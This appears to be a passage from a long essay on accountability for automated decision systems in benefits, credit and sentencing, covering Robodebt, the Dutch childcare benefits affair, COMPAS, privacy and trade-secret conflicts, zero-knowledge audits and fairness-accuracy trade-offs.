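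Sanctions were light in both cases. An Australian inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Some who still worked there received reprimands, fines or demotions, but the inquiry had no power to penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, but reversed that decision in 2025. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but an election two months later returned the same prime minister. Prosecutors declined to bring charges against the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

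### Class actions, ombudsmen and regulators

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. This makes small claims worth bringing, since a single claim for A$3,800 would not justify years of a lawyer's work in the Federal Court. It also makes it harder for a government to end the case by paying off whoever complained. But a class action can miss people too. The 125,000 claimants who registered for the latest Robodebt settlement equal less than a third of the number of people who had received unlawful demands. Someone also has to finance the case and will want a return. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the Robodebt litigation went to an appeal court in August over its share.

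An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies free of charge and can also examine the cases of people who did not complain. The Dutch national ombudsman did this in a 2017 report on 232 families whose childcare benefit the authority had stopped. He recommended that the authority compensate them, but most of them waited years. Ombudsmen can usually only make recommendations, and they depend on what agencies tell them. Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt the same year and asked for clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission later found that the departments had misled his office.

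Unlike either of these, a regulator with the right powers can reopen every similar case, whether or not anyone has complained. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require all the firms that made a certain mistake to review their past decisions and pay the customers who lost money. Data protection authorities can order an organisation to change its practices, but their fines go to the state, so Uber's drivers get nothing from the Dutch fine of €825 million, even if it is upheld on appeal.

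For repeated software errors, the regulator's model seems the best of the three, because the organisation already has the records needed to find everyone affected. It works only where such a regulator exists, and most benefits agencies don't have one.

### How much private law already offers

Some lawyers think that people harmed by automated decisions need new rights, while others point out that courts already have many tools. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026) summarises a paper by Duha Ali that compares American law with international principles on human rights, consumer protection and AI. Nobody can enforce these principles directly against a company, but Ali finds that American law already enforces much of their content, at least on paper. Discrimination law covers practices that disadvantage a group even without intent, and the statutes on credit and housing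 let victims themselves sue. Ali also looks to contracts with vendors, emerging theories in tort law and the duties of company directors to close the remaining gap.

In the EU, the GDPR lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach claim compensation, including for distress.

Sceptics object less that rights are missing than that they are hard to use. A rejected applicant rarely has a contract with the company that scored her, and tort law in many countries restricts compensation for purely financial loss. Even when a rule has clearly been broken, the law may treat it as protecting someone else. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague considered a claim by the children of a childcare benefits victim. The state had already accepted liability to their mother, but the court held that the rules it had broken protected her as the applicant, not her children. The children won on a different ground,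 that the state had foreseeably driven the family into serious hardship and had failed to take their interests into account. The court called the case exceptional and warned that other children can't rely on it automatically. It has yet to decide what these claimants lost. Members of parliament were asking the government about the ruling a week later, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

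Evidence is the other obstacle. As Rana points out, a rejected applicant doesn't know which version of the software assessed her or why she fell below its threshold, and she would be suing the organisation that does. Courts can order it to disclose its records, but Ali mentions a 2026 ruling in Mobley v. Workday that narrowed the applicants' access to the vendor's bias tests.

The two Robodebt settlements show how much compensation can depend on access to evidence. The first case relied mainly on unjust enrichment, an old doctrine under which a person can recover money that someone else had no right to take. It supported refunds and interest, but not compensation for years of fear and pursuit by debt collectors. The lawyers later relied on misfeasance in public office, which applies when officials knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers and cause harm. This claim was also centuries old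 and in principle available from the start, but the victims needed proof of what officials had known. They got much of it from the royal commission, which had powers that no private claimant has. The additional payment was nearly five times the first.

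## Conflicts with privacy, trade secrets and protection against gaming

Holding an organisation to account requires information, as the victims of Robodebt found, but there is sometimes a good reason to withhold it. The benefits office would have to know its claimants' religion, which is private, to find out whether its fraud tool treats claimants of one religion more harshly than those of another. An auditor would have to see the formula to check it, but the formula is what the provider sells and may be a trade secret. Someone who asks exactly what raises a score may be planning to use the answer to commit fraud without being detected.

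### Sensitive data and the AI Act's exception

The office can compare false positive rates for groups A and B only if it knows who belongs to which group. If the groups differ in ethnic origin, religion or health, the GDPR forbids the office from using that information unless an exception applies. This restriction does not cover sex or age.

The argument for collecting sensitive data such as ethnic origin is that an office can't detect discrimination without them, even by a model that doesn't use them. The objection is that data collected for one purpose tend to be used for others. Population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews in the Netherlands. In peacetime, the Dutch tax authority treated nationality as a sign of risk. The people a bias test is supposed to protect therefore have the most reason to refuse to provide such data.

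The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems, so a benefits office may now use such data to test its tool for bias itself. The EU justified the extension by pointing out that a deployer's own actions can cause bias too.

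Article 4a of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets strict conditions. The office must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and record why. It must replace names with codes, limit reuse, and control and document access. No other party may receive or see the data. The office must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January that such use remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review, and the final text contains those words.

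Two of these conditions may make good testing harder. If "other parties" includes a hired auditor, she would have to write the test, let the office run it and accept the totals without checking them. If an office corrects a bias in March and deletes the data, it has none left to test the model in September, after the provider has retrained it. The extension to deployers also does not require them to look for bias, so an office that prefers not to find any can choose not to collect the data.

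Privacy advocates may also worry that one exception will lead to others. White reported that in the separate negotiations on EU data protection law, member states want to allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with new safeguards. A claimant who gives her religion for a fairness test can't be sure what uses of that data the law will permit in five years.

### Guessing and asking

An organisation that doesn't know people's ethnic origin can guess it from a proxy, such as a surname or a neighbourhood. American regulators have done this to check lenders, which generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a claimant's surname belong to group A, so the odds that she does are 1.5 to 1. If members of A are twice as likely as other people to live in her district, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

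Errors in guessing which group people belong to distort the result, and the direction of the distortion depends on who is misclassified. The benefits office's improved tool wrongly flags 100 of the 800 innocent people in A and 50 of the 900 in B. The table shows what the office would find if it identified the groups in different ways.

| How the office identifies the groups | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Ratio |
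|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.25 |
| A guess that is wrong for a random fifth of people | 11.0% | 6.8% | 1.6 |
| A guess that recognises members of A only in one poor district | 17.5% | 6.2% | 2.8 |
| Voluntary answers after the flags | 6.7% | 5.6% | 1.2 |

Random errors mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. The third row assumes that half of A's innocent members live in the poor district and that 70 of the 100 wrong flags fall there. The guess counts everyone outside that district as B, which makes the gap look larger. An office using the same kind of proxy could therefore understate or overstate discrimination, and it couldn't tell which without some true data.

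Guessing people's sensitive characteristics instead of asking about them doesn't avoid the privacy problem either. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic count as sensitive data. People may also resent an official guess about their ethnicity more than a question about it.

Asking people is more respectful, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the last row, only 30 per cent of the innocent people wrongly flagged in A answer, because they no longer trust the office, compared with 60 per cent of all other innocent people. As a result, most of the gap disappears. The office can reduce this problem by asking when people apply, before it has flagged anyone.

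A national statistics agency sometimes already holds data on people's origins. It can match an office's list of flagged people with its own records and return only totals. Statistics Netherlands did this for the Dutch student finance body DUO, and the totals confirmed that DUO had checked students with a migration background more often. This seems the best option where such records exist, since the office never learns any individual's origin.

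### The cost of privacy noise

Publishing only totals can still expose individuals. If an office reports 10 flagged members of a small religious group in March and 11 in April, and only one person joined the group in between, her neighbours can work out that the office flagged her.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published figures. The office adds random noise so that, for every possible result,

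probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

In differential privacy, the office chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At an ε of 1, including a person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that data. At 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times.

The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the distribution has a scale of 1 ÷ ε and a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. If the true count is 10 and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and readers still get a fair idea of the number. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 14, and the published count would be below zero about 18 per cent of the time.

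The noise doesn't grow with the count, so it distorts the figures for large groups only slightly. With the office's 100 and 50 wrong flags and an ε of 0.1, the gap between the false positive rates would be 6.9 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2.4, and most readers would still see it. The figures become useless first for small minorities, whose treatment is often what people most want to check. Repeated publication makes this worse, because the values of ε for successive reports on the same people add up. An office that wanted a total of 1 for the year could use only a twelfth for each monthly report, and the noise in every count would have a standard deviation of about 17.

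Differential privacy limits what readers of a report can learn about individuals, but not what the office itself knows. An auditor bound by confidentiality could therefore work with exact counts while the public gets noisy ones, though the public would then have to trust the auditor's findings about the smallest groups.

### State v. Loomis

Providers have a fair argument for keeping their formulas secret. A company may spend years finding out which details predict fraud, and a rival could copy the resulting formula in an afternoon. If that happened often, fewer companies would invest in better tools. The argument is weaker when the formula helps decide whether someone goes to prison.

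In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Northpointe's COMPAS software rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the software had turned his answers into a score. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

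The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records behind his COMPAS risk score, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without it. The court held that judges may consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor. Reports that contain scores must include a warning that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few questions about it, and the court had refused to let Northpointe, its developer, file a brief.

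A defendant who checks the answers can find a wrong fact but not an unjustified weight given to a fact. Even a wrong fact can be hard to challenge. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a mistake in his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score. The warnings don't help judges much either, because judges learn that the score may be unreliable but can't tell how unreliable it is.

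A federal judge in Texas suggested a better compromise in 2017. Houston's school district rated teachers with a software company's secret formula and could dismiss those with low scores. The judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed and reasoned that, if they won, the company could keep its formula secret but the district would have to stop basing dismissals on it. This puts the burden on the organisation that chose a tool it couldn't explain, and gives it a reason to ask for more information when it buys the next one.

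Courts can also inspect the formula in confidence, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. This protects the provider well, but the affected person depends on the judge having access to a competent expert and may never learn everything the judge saw.

### Trade secrets in the EU data omnibus

European governments are having a related argument about the Data Act, a 2023 law that gives people access to data from connected products such as cars and factory machines. The law does not govern audits of decision systems. A driver could use it to obtain her car's data and dispute an insurance premium based on that data, but it would not give her the insurer's formula.

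Under Article 4(8), a company may refuse to share particular data in exceptional cases if it shows that disclosing a trade secret is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite any precautions. It must notify a national authority of the refusal. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) explains that the Commission did not change the substance of this rule, but some governments wanted more grounds for refusal and no automatic notification.

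Business groups wanted to go further. The Czech industry confederation, SP ČR (2026), called for excluding trade secrets from the Data Act altogether, arguing that proving harm case by case is uncertain and burdensome. The Czech government, by contrast, objected in comments to the Council of the European Union that a June draft made the exemption widely applicable and undermined the law's main principles. Austria complained in October that the draft still lacked clear rules on requests involving trade secrets, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026).

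Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists protecting trade secrets among the aims of the governments' October position, which Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The European Parliament is expected to decide on its own position in February.

If companies did not have to prove that disclosure would likely cause damage, the person asking for the information would have to prove that it is harmless or not a secret, without having seen it. This justifies the requirement, even though the companies are right that such proof takes work. If companies no longer had to report refusals, no authority would know how often they refused.

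### Gaming a disclosed rule

Suppose the bank in the loan example publishes its formula, which gives half a point for each month of steady income, subtracts two points for each missed payment and requires four points for approval. An applicant can raise her score by paying her bills on time, which the bank should welcome because it also makes her a safer borrower. She can also raise it by forging payslips, which hides her real income.

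Gaming can hurt honest people. If the loan is worth €300 to an applicant and forging each month of steady income costs her €40, she gains by forging up to seven months, which adds 3.5 points to her score. A bank that expected everyone to do this might raise its cut-off to 7.5. An honest applicant with no missed payments would then need 15 months of steady income instead of eight.

If the benefits office's checklist adds a point for a late form, a claimant may start sending her forms on time. She has deceived nobody, but she is no less likely to be committing fraud than before. The tool becomes less accurate because it relied on a weak sign of fraud, which is hardly her fault.

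The case for secrecy is strongest for fraud detection, because organised fraudsters study the rules and file many claims. America's tax agency keeps its formula for selecting returns secret for this reason. But a gang that files 50 claims with different details can learn a good deal about a secret rule by seeing which ones the benefits office checks, while an honest claimant who files only one learns nothing. If the office had told her that irregular earnings lead to checks, she could have sent her payslips with the form.

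The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. They ask how closely the details a system uses are tied to what it is trying to find out, how easily people can change those details, and whether the changes would lead to wrong decisions. On this test, the office could safely disclose that it uses earnings from payroll returns, which a claimant can't easily alter. It would have a better reason for not disclosing that it uses a detail that people report themselves and nobody verifies.

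An office can also publish the factors but withhold the weights and the cut-off, and check some claims at random. If it picked 75 of its 2,000 claimants by lottery, a fraudster who knew the whole rule would still have a nearly 4 per cent chance of being checked.

### What a zero-knowledge audit proves

An organisation that keeps its rule secret can use zero-knowledge proofs to convince an auditor that it follows the rule. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system for audits of this kind. Their example is a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The audit works like this:

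1. The auditor requests an audit, and the bank's engineers write down what they will prove, about which model and by which method.
2. The bank translates the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and makes a cryptographic commitment to it.
3. The bank sends the auditor a key for checking proofs.
4. The bank runs the model on an input from a set that the regulator has approved. It produces a proof that it knows secret weights w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x the input and y the score. The proof also covers the commitment and shows that the input is in the approved set.
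5. The auditor checks the proof with the key and never sees the weights.

For the loan formula, x would be six months of income and one missed payment, and y would be 1. The proof would show that the committed weights give that score, without revealing anything else about them. But anyone who saw two suitable applicants' details and scores could solve for both weights, so a formula this simple would not stay secret for long.

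The audit does not prove which model the bank uses for its customers. The bank could commit to the approved model and use another one in practice, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Ruling this out would require something else, such as special hardware that certifies which program is running. The audit is also inexact, because the proof covers a rounded version of the model, with a relative error of up to one in a thousand. That error could move a score of 0.5603 below a cut-off of 0.56.

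A model can calculate correctly and still be unfair. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave checks of dataset fairness to future work, although they cite an earlier system that can verify some measures of group fairness.

The computing time required depends on how many decisions need a proof. For a small credit model, one proof took about 0.74 seconds on an Apple workstation, roughly 100,000 times as long as calculating the score, and the auditor's check took 0.15 seconds. At that speed, proving the decisions on all 10,000 claims a benefits office handles in a year would take about two hours, which is feasible. Proofs for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took nearly eight seconds each, and language models are far larger.

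A busy lender could prove only a random sample of its decisions. But if it proved one decision in a hundred and secretly used another model for 100 applicants, it would have a 37 per cent chance of not being caught. Secure hardware adds much less computation than such proofs, at worst roughly doubling the total computing time, but the auditor must then trust the manufacturer.

These audits suit an auditor who needs assurance and a provider who needs secrecy, but they offer less to the claimant with irregular earnings. Even with proof that the office had used the approved model on her claim, she would still need someone to tell her that her earnings had raised the score.

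## Conflicts with accuracy, cost, consistency and learning from error

Privacy and secrecy limit what anyone can find out about a system, and acting on the findings can conflict with other goals. An office that treats groups more equally may catch less fraud, and one that punishes mistakes may stop hearing about them. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable, but others come from the design of a tool, a law or a routine, and a better design can remove them.

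### Accuracy

A fairness requirement can't improve on the best possible rule. Suppose the benefits office lists every rule it could use to choose 375 claims for investigation, and counts the frauds that each would find. It then crosses out the rules that treat groups too unequally. The best remaining rule was already on the first list, so it can't beat the original winner. If R is the full list, F the shortened one and U(r) the number of frauds that rule r finds, then

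max U(r) for r in F ≤ max U(r) for r in R

This much is built in, but the inequality doesn't say how large the loss is, and it may be zero.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much less violent crime is prevented when detention decisions must meet a fairness requirement. They used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, where the COMPAS dispute began. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years and compared rules that would each detain 30 per cent of defendants before trial. The rule that prevented the most violent crime applied one risk threshold to everyone. It would detain 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Meeting a fairness requirement meant using different thresholds for the two groups, which released some higher-risk people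 and detained lower-risk people instead.

| Requirement | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making models fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where a model decides who gets scarce help or attention. The settings were mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of going back to jail; housing inspections in San José; support for students in El Salvador who might drop out; and advice for teachers raising money online. The uncorrected models reached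 people in need far more often in some groups than in others. In Kansas, the rate was about 50 per cent higher for white people. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group to even out these rates, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different units. The benefits office's tool flags 375 people, of whom 225 are guilty, and misses 75 frauds. If the office drops the 30 lowest-scoring flags in group A, half of them correct, and adds the 30 highest-scoring unflagged people in group B, of whom 40 per cent are guilty, the false positive rate falls from 12.5 to 10.6 per cent in group A and rises from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent in group B. The tool now finds 222 frauds, so precision falls by 0.8 percentage points, which Rodolfa and colleagues would call negligible. But undetected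 frauds rise from 75 to 78, an increase of 4 per cent, which is closer to the measure Corbett-Davies and colleagues use.

The amount of fraud missed also depends on how many of the people just below the cut-off are guilty. If only 10 per cent of the people added in B were guilty, the tool would find 213 frauds, and undetected fraud would rise by 16 per cent. An office can work this out from its own data before deciding whether fairness would leave too much fraud undetected.

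Many tools also perform well below what is possible. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. A tool below the frontier can improve on both goals.

In American property tax, accuracy and fairness seem to improve together. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and most estimates rely on few details, which pulls them towards the average. If a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1 per cent tax takes 1.2 per cent of the cheaper home's real value and 0.9 per cent of the more expensive one's. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) analysed 26 million sales and simulated giving a valuation model more information about each house. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both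 improved in 907 of them. When they added public census data to counties' existing valuations, both changed significantly in 238 counties and both improved in 229 of them.

This is strong evidence about property tax, but fairness there means that errors should not fall more heavily on cheap homes, which ties it closely to accuracy. Smith and colleagues also warn that assessors already near the frontier may face a real trade-off. Appeals in Cook County, which come mostly from owners of expensive homes, show how one can arise. They corrected overestimates, which made the valuations more accurate on average but the tax less fair.

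A fairer tool sometimes appears less accurate only because the records used to measure accuracy are wrong. Suppose the office's files list 30 people in group A as fraudsters when they had only misread a form. A tool that flags them is credited with catching 30 frauds, while a fairer tool that leaves them alone appears to miss 30. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off a false one for this reason. *ABCFair* (2024) tested this on school performance data that contain both biased and unbiased labels. As models trained on the biased labels became fairer, they seemed to lose accuracy, but they gained accuracy when scored against the unbiased labels. A fairness requirement helps in this way only if it counteracts the bias in the records. Few datasets have both kinds of label, so an office would need to check a random sample of claims carefully to find out whether it does.

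Developers also often have several models of similar accuracy to choose from. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes how such models can differ in fairness, so a developer may be able to choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. Under American employment law, if a hiring method disadvantages a group and the employer shows that it serves a genuine business need, an applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need too. But *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the simplest ways to find an alternative require the employer's model or much of its training data, which applicants rarely have. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that the firm should have to search instead. That seems right, since the firm can compare models much faster than an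 applicant can.

### Cost, speed and the argument over delay

Testing, records and review cost money, but estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost differ widely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system for products that safety law already covers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites the Commission's original impact assessment, which estimated that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that. The statement also cites a German industry association's study that puts the initial cost at €600,000.

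Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. A quality management system, the documented procedures for how a company develops and checks its products, can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, while Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it. Counting this cost makes more sense for a start-up than for a manufacturer of medical devices. The €600,000 figure also includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, which the provider of a fraud tool would not normally need because the Act allows self-assessment.

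The burden of accountability costs depends as much on a provider's number of customers as on the total. At the impact assessment's upper figures, a provider would spend €919,000 over five years. Divided among 50 benefits offices, that is about €3,700 per office per year. A provider with one customer would have to charge that customer the full amount or stop offering the system. Cost and accountability therefore conflict most for small providers, and shared tests and standard documents would reduce the conflict.

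The European Commission gave a similar reason for delaying the high-risk duties to December 2027, warning that late standards and other hold-ups could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities. A company that guesses what a standard will require may have to redo the work. Besides a delay, DIGITALEUROPE asked that products such as machinery and medical devices follow the AI rules through their own safety laws, so that manufacturers would not have to prove the same thing under two sets of rules.

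Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments barely changed this. Digital rights groups criticised the same amendments for weakening protection. Both criticisms of the delay can be right, because postponing a duty neither makes it cheaper to meet nor protects anyone in the meantime.

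These cost estimates count only what organisations spend, not what affected people lose while they wait. If the benefits office wrongly flags 150 people a year, it will wrongly flag another 200 during the 16 months of delay. The new duties would not have prevented all of these errors, but if they had prevented one in ten, the delay harms 20 people at this office, and many offices use such tools.

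Speed is easier to reconcile with fair treatment. If staff had to read every claim, everyone would wait for their money. The office can instead let software approve straightforward claims at once and have staff read only those it might refuse. It can also keep paying existing claimants while staff read their files. Some of that money will go to fraudsters and the office won't recover it, but the office can absorb such a loss more easily than a tenant can miss a month's rent.

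### One rule and the individual case

Software applies the same rule to everyone, which many people regard as its main attraction. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a single risk threshold as one important form of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. They also quote Eric Holder, a former US attorney general and critic of risk scores, who said that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice".

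The computer scientist Reuben Binns developed Holder's side of the argument in 2022. He uses "individual justice" for the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits rather than generalising from other people's. On this view, more data doesn't solve the problem, because comparing a claimant with 50 very similar people instead of 5,000 roughly similar ones still means judging her by what others did. If individual justice matters, somebody has to be able to consider her case as a person would.

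People generalise too, but a caseworker can notice a fact that nobody thought to collect. Suppose the office requires claimants to report changes in earnings within 14 days, and two people report late, one because she forgot and one because she was in intensive care. Software that has only the dates must treat them alike. A caseworker can excuse the second, but a colleague might not excuse another claimant who was in intensive care, and the two patients would then be treated differently.

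In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 people in the United States each judged one of four scenarios about insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In three of the four, participants found decisions by people significantly more acceptable than automated ones. They valued attention to context but recognized that people can be biased. They liked software for structured tasks, such as checking whether applicants meet a job's formal requirements.

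Applying the same rule to everyone can hide the fact that a tool assesses some groups more carefully than others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk of reoffending above 30 per cent. A fifth of both black and white defendants would reoffend. The tool uses previous arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' histories and scores them all at 20 per cent. Every score is right on average and the threshold is the same for everybody, yet the court detains only the black defendants scored at 40 per cent.

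English law lets officials with discretion follow a general policy, provided they will listen to anyone with something new to say. The House of Lords upheld this compromise in 1970 in a case about investment grants. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders in the 1960s and applied for grants, but the Board of Trade had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25 each, and a cylinder cost about £20. The company lost, but the principle suits automated decisions well. The office can apply its 14-day rule with software as long as a claimant can reach someone with the power to make an exception.

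An office can also turn repeated exceptions into rules. Once caseworkers have excused several people for being in hospital, the office can write that exception into the software, and the next patient's case no longer depends on who opens her file. Most conflicts between consistency and individual attention result from rules that leave out something important, and the office can fix those rules. Some conflicts will remain because no rule anticipates everything, and the first person with a new kind of problem will always depend on somebody's judgement.

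### Sanctions and the reporting of errors

Accountability in Bovens's sense includes possible consequences. Fear of consequences is supposed to make people careful, but it can also make them keep quiet about mistakes. Suppose an investigator realises that the tool has been treating irregular earnings as undeclared income, and that she has upheld 20 such flags. Reporting the problem would immediately expose her own 20 mistakes, which nobody may ever notice if she says nothing.

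A law can make this dilemma worse, as in Finland. The Finnish constitution makes each civil servant responsible for the lawfulness of her official acts, and someone she has wronged can ask for her punishment as well as for damages. When the government drafted rules for automated administration, which took effect in May 2023, it wanted identifiable people to answer for each system. Its bill required authorities to document who had worked on a system, who had approved it and who was responsible for testing it. Parliament kept the main principles but required somewhat less detail. Such records are a good answer to the problem of many hands, but the people named in them know they might face criminal charges, which gives them a reason not to mention near misses.

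Researchers who study accidents have long worried that blame hinders learning from error. Sidney Dekker argues that prosecuting people for errors doesn't prevent the next accident, because an accident in a complex system has several causes and a trial concentrates on one person. In a study of British train companies, front-line staff were reluctant to report problems to their managers and almost unanimously wanted to keep a confidential reporting system. Doctors discuss mistakes less freely when they expect lawsuits. This evidence shows that blame discourages reporting, but not how many errors a benefits agency would avoid by blaming less.

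Dekker and others propose a "just culture", which protects honest reporting but keeps people responsible for their duties. Since 2014, European aviation law has barred employers from penalising staff on the basis of what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of a clear risk. A benefits office could adopt the same threshold. This would protect the investigator who reports her 20 mistakes, but not a colleague who discovered the fault and deleted the evidence. The office would still have to repay every claimant, because compensation need not depend on finding anyone guilty.

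The conflict between accountability and learning from error comes mostly from a design choice to use one report both to learn from an error and to punish the person who made it. Separating these uses creates a smaller problem, because victims may need the report as evidence. The office could protect the investigator and still give claimants the logs of what happened to them.

Aviation may also be too favorable a comparison, because pilots can die from a fault they hide and officials do not face that risk. In Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials gave early warnings and the people in charge did not act on them, so silence was not the main problem. Protecting those who reported would have changed little unless someone had also faced consequences for ignoring them. This suggests directing sanctions more at managers who disregard warnings than at staff who make mistakes.

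Reports are also more useful if other organisations can read them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the reports seem to be mainly for supervising providers, and it is unclear how much other organisations would learn from them. During negotiations on the Act, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a European database like the one for industrial accidents. A database would still miss many errors in benefits and credit, because no single case looks like a serious incident. For example, the same problem might leave ninety claimants each paying €90 in late-rent charges.

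### Ways of settling what remains

Better data, cheaper tests and protected reporting don't resolve some conflicts, so someone has to decide them. One method is to rank rights above other goals. A law could forbid offices to stop a payment without a hearing, however much fraud this lets through. Claimants then wouldn't have to win an argument about costs each time. But a ranking doesn't resolve the conflict when two highly ranked rights collide, as privacy and equal treatment do when a bias test requires data on people's religion. Applied strictly, it could also require an office to spend millions on a tiny improvement, so ranking works best for a few basic protections.

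Cost-benefit analysis puts everything on one scale. Let v be the value of catching a fraud, h the harm of wrongly flagging someone, and p the chance that a claimant is guilty. Leaving aside staff costs, a flag does more good than harm if pv is greater than (1 − p)h, which means

p > h ÷ (v + h)

If v is €3,000 and h is €1,000, the office should flag anyone with more than a 25 per cent chance of guilt. If a flag also stops the person's payments and h rises to €4,500, the cut-off should be 60 per cent. An office that sets the cut-off at 50 per cent is treating v and h as equal, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. The method is useful because it exposes such assumptions, but it adds up gains and losses across people, so a small saving for each of a million taxpayers can outweigh the eviction of one tenant.

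A third approach is public justification. Binns argued in 2018 that organisations should defend their systems with reasons that all reasonable people could accept despite their different values. An organisation that said its system catches more fraud per investigation might pass this test, but one that said the claimants it investigates rarely complain would not. The test is better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. For example, reasonable people could defend a cut-off of either 50 or 60 per cent.

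Bosri and colleagues asked survey participants to trade fairness against accuracy, and between 68 and 80 per cent in each scenario preferred the more accurate options. The survey can't support an agency's claim that the public consents to a biased tool, because it described bias as favouring brunettes, a group with no history of exclusion. Its fairest option also gave "highly incorrect" results, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues found accuracy losses of a percentage point or less. Preferences also changed with the setting. When fairness competed with the privacy of people in the training data, 76 per cent put fairness first in hiring, but 60 per cent put privacy first for mortgages.

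Taxpayers have a claim to be heard because they pay for undetected fraud, and so do claimants, because they bear the errors. The provider, which often sets the default cut-off, has the weakest claim. An elected body could set the values of v and h in public after hearing from claimants, and the office could publish the resulting errors. Amsterdam had part of this arrangement, but its Participation Council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the Smart Check pilot despite the council's objections.
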